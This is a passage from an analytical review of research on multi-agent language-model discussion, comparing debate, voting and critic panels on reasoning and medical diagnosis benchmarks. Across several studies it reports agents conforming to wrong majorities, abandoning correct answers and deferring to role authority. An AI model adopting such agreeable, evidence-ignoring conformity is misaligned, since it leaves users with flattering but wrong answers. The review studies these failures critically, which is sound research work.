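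Discussion scored highest in every row, and reflecting alone lowered the score in two of them. So at least for GPT-3.5, a second attempt at the question does not explain the gain. Discussion's advantage over voting is less certain. Du and colleagues used only 100 questions per test in the table, so a lead of four points on the maths problems could easily be chance, though the lead of almost thirteen on arithmetic is harder to attribute to chance. The discussions also generated at least twice as many answers as the votes counted.

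The trick questions are particularly favorable to discussion because the model initially gets 74% of them wrong. A debate could therefore turn right answers wrong at almost three times the rate at which it corrected wrong ones without lowering overall accuracy. The eleven-point gain is real for these questions, but the same debate might lower accuracy on easier ones.

A group can recover even when every agent starts out wrong, which a majority vote can never do. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard work out how long it takes to download a 200 GB file at 2 GB a minute. The computer restarts 40% of the way through, which takes 20 minutes, and the download then begins again from zero. ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes because it assumed that the download would resume where it had stopped. Bard's answer of 100 minutes was also wrong, but it had correctly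 calculated that the whole file takes 100 minutes to download. In its second answer, ChatGPT added that figure to the 40 minutes before the restart and the 20 minutes for the restart, which gave the correct answer of 160 minutes.

A vote would have discarded Bard's reasoning along with its answer. Human groups with divided information often fail to benefit from each other's reasoning, but these agents benefited because the program copied each one's full working to the other. Du and colleagues say they found many such cases but do not count them, so it is unclear how much of the average gain these cases explain.

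Their results also suggest where discussion will fail. When all the copies gave the same answer, Du and colleagues found it very difficult to persuade any of them to change. They took this as a sign that the model was confident in the fact, and suggested measuring confidence by how hard the model is to persuade. But copies can also agree because a shared anchor led them to the same wrong answer, and then they are just as hard to correct. Some discussions also ended with every agent confidently affirming a wrong answer.

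Du and colleagues also found that agents tended to be agreeable, and that prompts that made them slower to change their answers led to longer discussions and better final answers. This counts against the idea that a model's main weakness is failing to revise its answers. GPT-3.5 seems to have revised too little when it reflected alone, but too readily when it discussed a question with other agents.

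### A test on real misdiagnoses

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Clinical Decision-Making Through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tests most directly whether discussion corrects an early wrong answer. Ke and colleagues found 37 suitable published case reports whose authors blamed a misdiagnosis on cognitive bias. They used 15 and added an unpublished case from a critical care doctor's experience. In one case, doctors had diagnosed heart failure in an older woman with a cough and breathlessness who actually had tuberculosis. She was taking infliximab, which weakens the immune system. The agents received only the information available up to the point of the wrong diagnosis, with written descriptions in place of images.

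The agents were copies of GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model now several generations old. One agent played a junior resident who gave the first diagnosis and, after the discussion, a final diagnosis with one alternative. A second resident criticised the first diagnosis and argued for others, and a recorder summarised the discussion. The researchers tested this team of three and two teams of four. One team of four added a specialist, and the other added a senior doctor who pointed out cognitive biases and tried to stop the group from settling on a diagnosis too soon. Each team diagnosed each of the 16 cases five times. For comparison, three doctors with at least five years' experience diagnosed the same cases alone.

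| Group | First diagnosis right | Final diagnosis right |
|---|---|---|
| Two residents and a recorder | 0 of 80 | 51 of 80 |
| The same, with a specialist | 0 of 80 | 55 of 80 |
| The same, with a senior doctor | 0 of 80 | 61 of 80 |
| Doctors working alone | 13 of 48 | 23 of 48 |

In one case, a young woman had sudden, sharp pain on the left side of her chest that eased when she sat forward, and her doctors had read her chest X-ray as showing nothing acute. Like her doctors, the first agent diagnosed a blood clot in the lung. After the discussion, it changed its diagnosis to the correct one, pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. The team with the senior doctor reached this diagnosis in all five runs. A pneumothorax usually shows on an X-ray, so the agents had to discount the written report that had misled her doctors, and they did so without seeing the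 image.

### How much of the improvement came from discussion

These results show that a group can abandon a wrong first diagnosis, at least when the first agent is cooperative. They don't show that GPT-4 Turbo needed a group to do so, because Ke and colleagues partly induced the error. Their prompt told the first agent to make swift assumptions, which may be why its first diagnosis was never right, while the doctors' first choices were right in 27% of their attempts. The same prompt told the agent to welcome feedback and consider alternatives. A model that reaches a wrong answer by its own reasoning, without such instructions, may be less likely to change it.

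The experiment also did not test whether the first diagnosis could have been corrected without discussion. It did not have a single agent review the case a second time, or have a group of agents answer without the instruction to be hasty and then vote. Since the other agents all saw the first diagnosis before they spoke, it is unclear whether they corrected the first agent with better arguments or would have been right on their own.

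Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. The first diagnosis was a single answer, but the final one counted as right if either the agent's preferred diagnosis or its alternative was correct. For a young patient with diabetes and too much lactic acid in the blood, the right answer was thiamine deficiency. After discussion, the first agent ranked it first in three of five runs and second, behind a gastrointestinal disorder, in the other two. Without any discussion, the doctors' score rose from 13 to 23 of 48 when Ke and colleagues counted second and third choices as well as the first. The extra guess therefore biases the comparison between the agents' first and final answers in favour of the final ones. It does not favour the agents over the doctors, who had three guesses to the agents' two.

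The choice of cases matters even more, because in every case the obvious diagnosis had misled real doctors. A critic who always recommended looking for another diagnosis would always have been right. No first diagnosis was correct, so discussion had no correct diagnoses to overturn. In the formula for accuracy after discussion, p is therefore zero and only the correction rate r is left. Ke and colleagues found an impressive correction rate, but their experiment could not measure how often the same critic would talk an agent out of a correct diagnosis.

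GPT-4 Turbo may also have known some of the cases, since its training data ran to April 2023 and 11 of the 15 published reports had appeared by the end of 2022. Recall alone can't explain the results, because the first diagnoses were all wrong. But the instruction to be hasty could have kept the model from using what it remembered until the other agents prompted it to think again. The researchers included the unpublished case to address this problem, though one case is too few to settle it.

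The results also do not establish that the senior doctor made the difference. The best team had ten more successful runs than the smallest, but each case was run five times, and those runs are not independent. Two cases that went from always wrong to always right would account for the whole gap. The statistical comparison with the doctors has the same weakness because it treats the 80 runs as 80 separate cases. Even with that generous assumption, the team of three was not significantly better than the doctors.

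### Microsoft's simulated panel

A better-known medical system comes from Microsoft. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The system starts with two or three sentences about a patient. It must then ask questions, order tests and decide when it has enough evidence for a diagnosis. A separate model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. Early mistakes are therefore harmful, because a system that pursues the wrong disease will order the wrong tests.

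One model plays all five doctors on the panel. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and the second picks the tests that would best tell them apart. The third looks for anchoring and for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors and inconsistencies. The five then agree on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

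In Microsoft's headline comparison, the most accurate version of its system, using OpenAI's reasoning model o3, was right in 85.5% of cases, while 21 generalist doctors averaged 20% on a subset of 56. But o3 without any panel was right in 78.6%. The standard panel raised this to 81.9%, about ten more cases, which was not a statistically significant difference. The version that reached 85.5%, which was significantly better than o3 alone, ran several panels independently and had another panel choose among their diagnoses, so its result combines discussion with the benefit of pooling several attempts. With o3, the standard panel more clearly improved the average cost of tests, which fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case.

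Weaker models gained more. Across models from several companies, the panel added an average of 11 percentage points, and the gains were significant for every model except o3 and the smaller o4-mini. But the lone models had only a short prompt telling them to ask questions, order tests and gather enough evidence. It didn't tell them to rank their hypotheses or look for evidence against the leading one, as the panel's prompt did. The 11 points could therefore come entirely from better instructions rather than from the division into five characters. Giving a lone model the panel's full instructions would make the comparison fairer.

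Nori and colleagues read through cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed, and concluded that o3 often seemed to anchor on its first impression while the panel looked for contrary evidence. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In its first round, the panel considered poisons available in the hospital. It then asked the patient about hand sanitizer and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. The panel avoided the wrong hypothesis rather than correcting it, and the paper does not report how often either happened.

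*Science* published a version of the research in October 2026. *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), from the Chinese technology site DoNews, reports that the panel was about 83% accurate, against about 36% for doctors who could look things up. It also describes a GPT-5 case in which the patient had weak legs, bleeding gums and missing teeth. Working alone, GPT-5 pursued a diagnosis of nerve damage. The panel connected the gums and teeth with an earlier stomach bypass and a diet with little fruit, and a vitamin C test confirmed scurvy. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system also scored 80% on a separate set of emergency department cases, again in simulation.

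The physician Yusuf Yesil (2026), in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*, attributes most of the system's success to the underlying model. Yesil gives no figures, but the 2025 results support the claim for o3, which was already far ahead of the doctors on its own and gained only about three points from the panel.

### Medical systems with better comparisons

*One Panel Does Not Fit All* (Lu, Lin and Zhang, 2026) comes closer to a fair test of Ke and colleagues' approach. It compared several methods using the same underlying models and the same 2,000 hospital notes. One method, like Ke and colleagues', had a critic challenge a first answer. For each patient, the system had to pick the correct diagnoses from a list that also contained wrong ones. The patients were not selected because doctors had been misled, so a critic could make answers worse as well as better.

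Lu and colleagues also built their own panel. A lead agent makes a first judgment and picks three specialists to suit the patient. Each specialist accepts a diagnosis, rejects it or abstains, without seeing the others' votes. If they disagree, the lead agent reads their reasons and decides. The scores below, out of 100, measure how well a system finds the right diagnoses and leaves out wrong ones.

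| Model | One agent | Majority vote | Critic | Panel with a lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 78.7 | 85.8 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 81.1 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8 | 74.0 | 75.6 | 82.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.0 | not tested | not tested | 91.3 |

The critic helped two models by more than four points but did not help the third, GPT-OSS-20B. With the critic, GPT-OSS-20B made every choice correctly for only 47% of patients, down from 60%. Ke and colleagues' cases could not reveal this danger. But the critic beat the majority vote with two of the three models, so a vote would not always have provided the same benefit.

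The panel did better than a single agent for each of the four models, but the gain was small for GPT-5.4, the most capable. The share of patients with every choice right rose from 74.65% to 75.65%, or 20 more patients in 2,000.

In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a lead agent correctly overruled two of three specialists. The two had rejected a diagnosis of mastitis, an inflammation of the breast, because the patient had no abscess or signs of wider illness. The third accepted it because the breast was red and swollen. The lead agent sided with the third, reasoning that an early case would not yet show the missing signs. But the specialists never responded to one another, so the example is stronger evidence for letting a judge read several independent opinions than for discussion.

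The gains reported for other recent systems are harder to trace to a cause. *Agentic AI in medicine*, a review from July 2026, cites a system, modelled on hospital team meetings, that diagnosed rare diseases more accurately than single models did. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) reports that its team of agents reduced premature closure and reached better final diagnoses, but better diagnoses can have many causes.

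*MeDxAgent* (2026) examines what each part of a team of agents contributes. On their own, its group of specialists and its agent with a medical knowledge base were overconfident and tended to stop too early. Another agent, which looked for missing evidence, was prone to confirmation bias. Each still improved the combined system, where the wider range of candidate diagnoses reduced anchoring. The researchers don't claim this holds for other systems, but the result suggests that adding specialists is not enough if they all become confident at the same time.

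### Where discussion has the most to offer

The case for discussion is strongest when one agent is anchored and its peers are not. Suppose a cue misleads each of five agents 30% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote between two answers will fail in 16% of cases, because at least three agents will be wrong. But all five will be wrong in only 0.2% of cases, so at least one agent could nearly always object. If the cue instead misleads all five together 30% of the time, the vote will fail in 30% of cases, and no agent will be left to disagree in any of them.

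A dissenter also needs an argument that the others can check. The circle puzzle and the download problem are hard to get right at first, but the correct reasoning is easy to follow once another agent has written it down. Many diagnoses are harder to check because the same symptoms fit several diseases, and an agent can plausibly defend the wrong one.

How much discussion helps also depends on who makes the final decision. If one agent in five is anchored, a majority vote gives the right answer without discussion. In Ke and colleagues' teams, the hasty first agent also gave the final diagnosis, so its mistake would have stood unless the others led it to change its answer. Discussion can help much more in a system like that than in one decided by majority vote.

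## The case that discussion entrenches early errors

The opposing view is that discussion makes an early wrong answer harder to remove. Once agents can see one another's answers, each can adopt the majority's answer instead of checking it, which makes the majority look more convincing to the rest. An agent that started out right is then more likely to give up its answer than to win the others over. Researchers have tested this by showing single models the answers of invented peers, much as Asch did with students, and by tracking how agents' first answers change in real discussions.

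### How often models give up a right answer

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, gave models 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions, first alone and then after six invented agents had all given the same wrong answer. Five leading models of 2024 then missed between 10% (Llama 3.1 405B) and 40% (Gemma 2 27B) of the questions they had answered correctly alone, with GPT-4o missing 24%. The average share missed across the five models rose from 23.5% to 31.3% when the six agents had given right answers in several earlier rounds, so an agent with a good record is more likely to mislead others when it is wrong.

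Weng and colleagues also varied the size of the majority, and errors generally rose most when the last dissenter joined it. But one of the two models they tested this way, Qwen2-72B, sometimes did worse with a single dissenter than with none. Their most striking result, a fall in Llama 3 70B's error rate from 69.9% to 32.6% as the majority shrank from six agents to three, reflects distrust rather than conformity. The six had been wrong in earlier rounds but gave the right answer in the last one, so a model that erred had refused to follow a correct majority.

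Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, provide cleaner evidence on how the number of peers matters. They tested 23 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. One wrong peer made the models abandon 11% of their right answers for the peer's answer, and four wrong peers who agreed with each other raised this to 23%. Unlike most conformity experiments, theirs also showed each model peers who all gave the right answer to questions the model had got wrong.

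| Questions | Right answers given up for the peers' wrong one | Wrong answers given up for the peers' right one |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 22.8% | 59.6% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA) | 54.8% | 70.0% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 71.0% | 94.3% |

On the exam questions, the models were more than twice as likely to switch from a wrong answer to a right one as the reverse, so they were not simply copying their peers. On the factual questions, which they answered correctly only 9% of the time when working alone, they adopted almost any answer their peers gave.

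Some of the right answers were lucky guesses, which a model has no basis for keeping when challenged. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at the right answers that models had kept when one peer contradicted them. When four peers did so, the models still changed 15% of these answers on the exam questions and 34% on the hard science questions.

The newest models also conform, though not to everything. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. They had each model complete sentences such as "Despite its plain appearance, the soup at the small roadside café was surprisingly ___" 100 times each and recorded the words it used. Then they gave the model a choice of words and told it that the other participants had all picked one it rarely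 used.

When the other participants picked a word that the model sometimes wrote itself, that word's share of the model's choices rose by 22 percentage points with one other participant and by 49 with ten. With ten, the rise was 30 points for a word that the model had never written but that meant nearly the same as its favourite. There was no rise for a word with a quite different meaning. Going from five participants to ten made little difference. With ten, the rise for words the model sometimes wrote itself ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

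Most of these words fit the sentence, so a model that changes its choice has not made a mistake. But an early wrong diagnosis is usually plausible too. These results suggest that a group of current models would resist an absurd first answer but have much more trouble resisting a plausible one.

Other experiments found much less conformity. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026), twelve open-weight models adopted the wrong answer of seven unanimous peers 13.3% of the time, and 6.7% of the time when they reasoned step by step first. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), two Llama models ignored a unanimous wrong majority on a simple perceptual question almost every time. A third model, gpt-oss-120B, also ignored the majority but conformed once the researchers named the experiment. Some of the conformity in tests modelled on Asch's may therefore come from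 models reproducing a famous result.

At the other extreme, *Silent Dissent* (2026) reports that the share of agents that gave in to the majority ranged from 8% for a small Qwen model to 90% for a Llama model. Llama models appear at both ends of the range across studies, so the questions and prompts clearly matter as much as the model, and no single rate of conformity applies to all language models.

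### When models give way

Uncertainty explains much of the variation in how often models conform. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, measured how confident four small models were in their answers before introducing any peers. The models were less confident on questions where they later conformed than on those where they never did. One of them, Llama 3 8B, also conformed more in exam subjects where it was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across the 57 subjects. Hussain and Nielbo found a stronger correlation of −0.92 when they averaged across their 23 models.

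Wrong answers from peers also have more influence when they agree. In experiments by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, adding more participants who gave randomly chosen wrong answers hardly affected Llama 3 8B's accuracy, but accuracy fell when they all gave the same wrong answer. Groups with a shared anchor are vulnerable to this because their wrong answers tend to agree. A shared anchor also tends to cause errors on hard questions, where the remaining agents are least confident.

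Agents that give way to a majority entrench errors when they cannot tell whether the majority is right, and telling them to stand firm does not give them that ability. Hussain and Nielbo tested five prompt wordings meant to make models less conformist. The most effective, which had the model reflect on its answer, kept an extra 7.9% of right answers on the exam questions from being changed when peers were wrong. But it also made the models reject an extra 15.3% of corrections when peers were right.

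Reasoning before answering helped more when the model could work out the answer. In mathematics and the physical sciences, it led models to keep 7.2 percentage points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. In subjects that depend on remembering facts, it had no clear effect on either. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing some of their results, so the finding needs a new test. But it fits the examples that favour discussion, such as the circle puzzle and the download problem, where an agent could check a peer's argument.

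Models also conform for reasons unrelated to the evidence. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and gave its seven peers meaningless blue or green labels. The peers gave wrong answers under both labels, but the models adopted the wrong answer 16.4% of the time when the peers were blue and 4.2% when they were green. Adding one peer who gave the right answer didn't help if that peer belonged to the majority's group. Adding one from the other group made the models follow a majority of their own group even more often. Step-by-step reasoning removed most of these effects. Leaving agents unlabelled would also avoid them, but designers often label agents by name, role and maker.

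In all these tests, the peers follow a script in which the researcher has given them a wrong answer, and they never reconsider it. Only a live discussion can show whether agents form wrong majorities on their own.

### What happens when every agent can change its mind

Large groups of agents can settle on an answer that few of them would choose alone. In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes experiments by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues with groups of 50 agents. Each agent saw the others' current opinions and chose between two options. When the options were random letters, groups of GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus agents always became unanimous.

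In a later study, the team used opinions on matters such as environmental policy, where the models had their own preferences. Groups often got stuck on the side their members would have rejected individually, because a majority for it happened to form in the first few exchanges. A few stubborn agents could also change a whole group's opinion, and the group kept the new opinion after the researchers removed them. These experiments show how an early majority can sustain itself, but the agents saw only opinions without reasons, and the groups were about ten times larger than a typical committee.

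In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) studied ordinary discussions among three agents, with two rounds after the blind round. They formed ten teams from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small models from 2023 and 2024, and compared each team's majority vote before and after discussion. The table gives the percentage of right answers for six of the teams.

| Team | Everyday knowledge | Exam questions | School maths |
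|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| Three Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| Three Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

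Accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 comparisons across ten teams and three sets of questions. It fell for every team on everyday knowledge questions, but rose for six of the ten on school maths, where agents can check one another's working.

Some of the drops in accuracy are too large to be explained by a shortage of wrong answers to correct. The three Mistral agents began with about 34% of their verdicts right on the exam questions and ended with 24%. Even if discussion corrected none of their wrong verdicts, it must have turned 27% of the right ones wrong. If it corrected 10% of the wrong ones, it must have turned 47% of the right ones wrong.

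Wynn and colleagues also argue that discussion can do harm when strong agents outnumber weak ones, but their evidence is thin. In teams with two or three copies of GPT-4o mini, accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points, and the standard errors were mostly between one and three points. The clear losses came in teams with more of the weaker models.

Wynn and colleagues found that, in most settings, individual agents changed correct answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. In one maths problem, the agents had to work out how much more likely a die is to land above three than to show an even number twice in a row. GPT-4o mini correctly subtracted 25% from 50% and answered 25%. After reading the other agents' answers, it wrote that it was keeping their insights in mind and adopted an easily checked mistake. It put the chance of a second even number at one third, as though the first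 roll had removed an even number from the die, and changed its answer to 33.33%.

Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human approval has made models too agreeable, though they did not test this. They may also have encouraged agents to switch answers by prompting each one to use the others' reasoning as advice and give "an updated answer".

### What became of wrong majorities

The largest set of discussions comes from Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. They ran 7,300 tasks with groups of usually three, five or seven agents, all open-weight models from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS-120B. The agents typically answered first without seeing one another's answers, then discussed the question until they agreed or had completed five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the answer. The final answer was wrong in 3,543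 tasks.

Pitre and colleagues compared the majority's answer in the blind round with the group's final answer for six sets of questions. Each row of the table gives percentages of all the discussions of one set.

| Questions | Wrong at first, then right | Wrong throughout | Right at first, then wrong | Right throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances (FinQA) | 12.8 | 50.3 | 2.0 | 34.8 |
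| Facts from two sources (HotpotQA) | 24.9 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 36.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 13.2 | 32.5 | 1.4 | 52.8 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 56.2 | 36.6 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| Facts from several sources (MuSiQue) | 16.3 | 62.7 | 1.8 | 19.3 |
| Moral judgements (Ethics) | 3.3 | 26.3 | 12.3 | 58.3 |
| All | 20.7 | 40.6 | 3.6 | 35.0 |

The first majority was wrong in 61.3% of discussions. About a third of those groups recovered (20.7% of all discussions), and the rest stayed wrong. The first majority was right in the other 38.7%, and about 9% of those groups ended up wrong. Discussion therefore corrected almost six times as many group answers as it corrupted, and accuracy rose from 39% to 56%.

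That rise supports the use of discussion, since a majority vote would have left every wrong majority in place. So many groups started with a wrong majority that correcting a third of them brought a large gain. But a group that started with a wrong majority was still twice as likely to end wrong as right. For a group that has already settled on a wrong answer, these poor odds of recovery matter more than the average gain.

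The results were also mixed for agents who were right but outnumbered. In 13.5% of discussions, at least one agent had the right answer at first but the group ended up wrong. In 5.8%, the group adopted the answer of a minority that was right at first. A correct minority therefore prevailed about 30% of the time, more often than it would have in a vote.

By the same calculation, a correct minority prevailed about 41% of the time in groups of three agents but only 12% in groups of seven. One would expect this if agents conform to larger majorities. In a group of three, the minority is a single agent that needs to persuade only one other, but in a group of seven it may face six opponents.

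The figures for the medical exams look wrong. By this count, the first majority was right in only 7% of discussions, yet the groups' final answers were right in 63%. Guessing among four or five options would give 20 to 25%. Pitre and colleagues don't explain the low start, but they report that in half of the medical discussions at least one agent gave no usable answer at some point, usually because it wrote out its reasoning without naming an option. If the scoring counted such responses as wrong, some of the apparent corrections may only be cases where an agent finally named an option. But missing answers in half of the discussions can't explain wrong starts in 93% of them, so the scoring may have another fault.

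The case for discussion is weaker without the medical exams, but it still holds. Among the remaining discussions, about 27% of wrong majorities recovered, compared with 34% when the exams are included. Corrections outnumbered corruptions by almost four to one, and accuracy rose from about 44% to 55%.

Discussion lowered accuracy on the moral judgements from about 71% to 62%. On these questions, a correct minority prevailed in 1.9% of discussions and lost in 28.8%. An agent has no calculation or document to settle a moral question, so it has little to rely on besides the other agents' opinions.

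However, a group that stays wrong has not necessarily entrenched its error. On the MuSiQue questions, agents were right only 12 to 18% of the time without documents, and about half the time when they could search. An agent cannot recall a fact it has never encountered, however well the discussion goes. The 62.7% of MuSiQue discussions that were wrong throughout must therefore include many in which the agents lacked information, rather than failed to reconsider. The table also doesn't show how many groups would have recovered if each agent had tried again on its own.

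### Why discussions fail

Pitre and colleagues looked for what went wrong in the 3,211 failed discussions that lasted more than one round. A small language model, GPT-5.4-nano, summarised each discussion and suggested labels for its faults. The researchers grouped the suggested labels into a fixed list, using another model and some manual editing. "Premature consensus" means that agents agreed too early or followed the majority without checking. "Persistent wrong framing" means that they kept a mistaken interpretation after someone offered a correction or an alternative. For comparison, the researchers also labelled 500 discussions that ended with the right answer.

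| Fault | Failed discussions | Successful discussions |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent wrong framing | 60% | 8% |
| Premature consensus | 71% | 20% |
| Faulty reasoning or misreading of the task | 35% | 35% |
| Poor use of tools or evidence | 38% | 39% |

According to these figures, groups that failed made no more reasoning mistakes than groups that succeeded. The groups differed in whether they corrected their mistakes, as the entrenchment view predicts.

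The labels for the failed discussions agreed well with those of human annotators, who checked 200 of them. But the comparison with successful discussions has two serious problems. First, persistent wrong framing is partly the same thing as failure, since a group that keeps a mistaken interpretation will seldom reach the right answer. Second, the prompt for failed discussions included the outcome and an instruction to explain the failure, while the prompt for successful ones left out the outcome and allowed the model to report no faults. This difference would lead the model to report more faults in the failed discussions.

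For a system meant to predict faults before they happen, Pitre and colleagues took 152 questions that one group had answered correctly and another incorrectly. A different model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled all 304 discussions without knowing which had succeeded. It found premature consensus in 134 of them, about half of which ended in the right answer. The definition of premature consensus was also slightly different, so the labelling may not explain the whole gap between 71% and 20%. But with the same questions and a labeller blind to the outcome, early agreement no longer distinguished failure from success. Prakash and colleagues' junior doctors similarly closed most cases early and usually reached the right diagnosis.

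The second round, when agents first see one another's answers, appears to be the turning point. Pitre and colleagues found more faults in that round than in any other. Reasoning errors were less common than in the first round, when agents answered blind, but agreement errors were more common. In later rounds, a growing share of the faults were failures to correct an existing mistake.

Part of this pattern follows from the procedure. Agents cannot follow a majority before they can see it, so errors of agreement can hardly appear before the second round. The number of faults would also drop in later rounds because some groups have already finished. Still, a wrong majority can first sway the agents who disagree in the second round, so a designer who wants to keep those agents' original answers has to record them before then.

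The agents' stated confidence gives some support to the entrenchment view without relying on labels. Between the first and last rounds, average confidence rose by 5.5 points in discussions that ended right, from about 88 to 93 out of 100, and by 10.5 points in those that ended wrong, from about 79 to 89. Discussion thus removed more than half of the difference in confidence that might have warned a user not to trust the answer.

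### Medical teams that agree without checking

Agreement among agents that don't go back to the evidence would be especially worrying in medicine. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus*, looked for such agreement in six systems that imitate a team of specialists. They ran 2,400 medical questions, some with images, through each system, for a total of 14,400 cases. The teams were more accurate than a single model in some settings, but often less accurate where the single model was already strong.

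The researchers drew up a list of ten faults from records of the teams' discussions, then used another model, the auditor, to check each case for those faults as the discussion went on. Agents repeated their initial views instead of re-examining the evidence in 98.4% of cases. In 28.8%, the auditor found authority bias, meaning the team gave an agent's opinion extra weight because of that agent's role. Some of these teams sided with a specialist against the majority. In 5.1% of cases, a wrong consensus overrode a minority that was right.

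Agents also passed on mistakes about the evidence. In one case, an agent shown a photograph of a tissue specimen at first picked the right option, but it mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and misread the scene as an operation. The discussion then amplified this false description. Unsupported observations of this kind appeared in 16.6% of cases. Checking only the final answer would miss any that didn't change it.

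The 98.4% figure is the most dramatic of these results but the least informative. A case counted if the fault appeared in it even once. An agent that is right should also repeat its view, as a good dissenter would. And a fault that appears in almost every case, whether the team succeeds or fails, cannot explain why some teams fail.

The measured rates of the rarer faults depend more on the auditor's judgement. Three medical experts reviewed 200 cases in which the auditor had reported a fault and 200 in which it had not. By majority vote, they rejected 48 of the 200 reports and found six faults that the auditor had missed. The experts agreed only moderately with one another. These rates are therefore rough estimates, and a difference of a few points between two systems would mean little.

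Zhu, Gu and colleagues also report that authority bias grew as discussions went on, from 35.3% the first time a team combined its members' opinions to 68.8% the third time. Both figures are higher than the 28.8% for all cases, so they must come from a subset. Teams that combine opinions a third time have probably failed to agree twice, so the later figure describes the hardest disagreements. A lead agent may well fall back on rank when the arguments haven't settled the matter, but the rise doesn't show that a given team becomes more deferential the longer it talks.

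## The case that discussion adds little to a vote

Other researchers doubt that discussion does much to correct or entrench an early wrong answer. They argue that a group outperforms a lone agent mainly because it produces several answers, and that a majority vote captures most of this benefit without any discussion. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) supports this view with experiments and a theorem.

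### The same agents with and without discussion

Choi and colleagues compared the majority vote of five copies of a small model in the blind round with their majority vote after two, three or five rounds of discussion. The seven question sets covered arithmetic, school maths, medical and formal logic exams, everyday knowledge (two sets), and judging which of two texts is more helpful and less harmful. The table gives the average percentage of right answers.

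| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Majority vote | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Two rounds of discussion | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| Three rounds | 71.1 | 67.9 |
| Five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |

The vote used only five answers and did better than two rounds of discussion, which used fifteen. After five rounds, the Qwen groups did worse than a single agent. Results were similar when each agent read only some of the other agents' answers. Groups in which a central agent combined the answers did worse than a single agent, with both models and at every length of discussion.

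For Qwen, the vote's lead over a short discussion comes entirely from arithmetic. On the 100 arithmetic questions, the vote scored 99% and two rounds of discussion scored 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the discussion 73.4%. Voting works especially well on arithmetic because agents that make mistakes usually reach different wrong numbers. For Llama, the vote still leads by 2.5 points when arithmetic is excluded.

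On the medical questions, Qwen groups got 80.5% right after discussion and 79.4% by voting, a lead for discussion of three questions in 272. The lead grew to five questions when the researchers gave the agents roles such as doctor and psychologist. Llama groups got 82.0% right by voting, but 78.7% after two rounds of discussion and 74.6% after five.

Choi and colleagues also found that earlier studies may have understated the vote's accuracy because of how they extracted answers. When they scored Qwen's school maths answers with Du and colleagues' 2023 method, discussion beat the vote by 75.3% to 67.0%. The vote came out ahead, by 94.0% to 88.7%, when they told agents to put the final answer in a fixed format. A program that overlooks correct answers in the blind round lowers the vote's score, while discussion gives agents more chances to state their answers clearly. The same fault could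 explain some of the suspiciously large gains that Pitre and colleagues reported from discussion on medical exams.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) also found that unreadable answers were most common in the blind round. They therefore compared voting and discussion only on questions where every agent's answer was readable. On those questions, three rounds of discussion among three copies of a model beat the first vote by 1.2 percentage points with Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 E4B. With Llama 3.1 8B, the lead was 0.5 points, which could be chance.

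### Tests on stronger models

Choi and colleagues also tested groups of three GPT-4 agents on four of the question sets, in case small models were too weak to use one another's arguments. After one to three rounds of discussion, the groups' accuracy was within 1.6 points of the vote's. But GPT-4 already got over 99% of the arithmetic right by voting, so discussion could improve little there.

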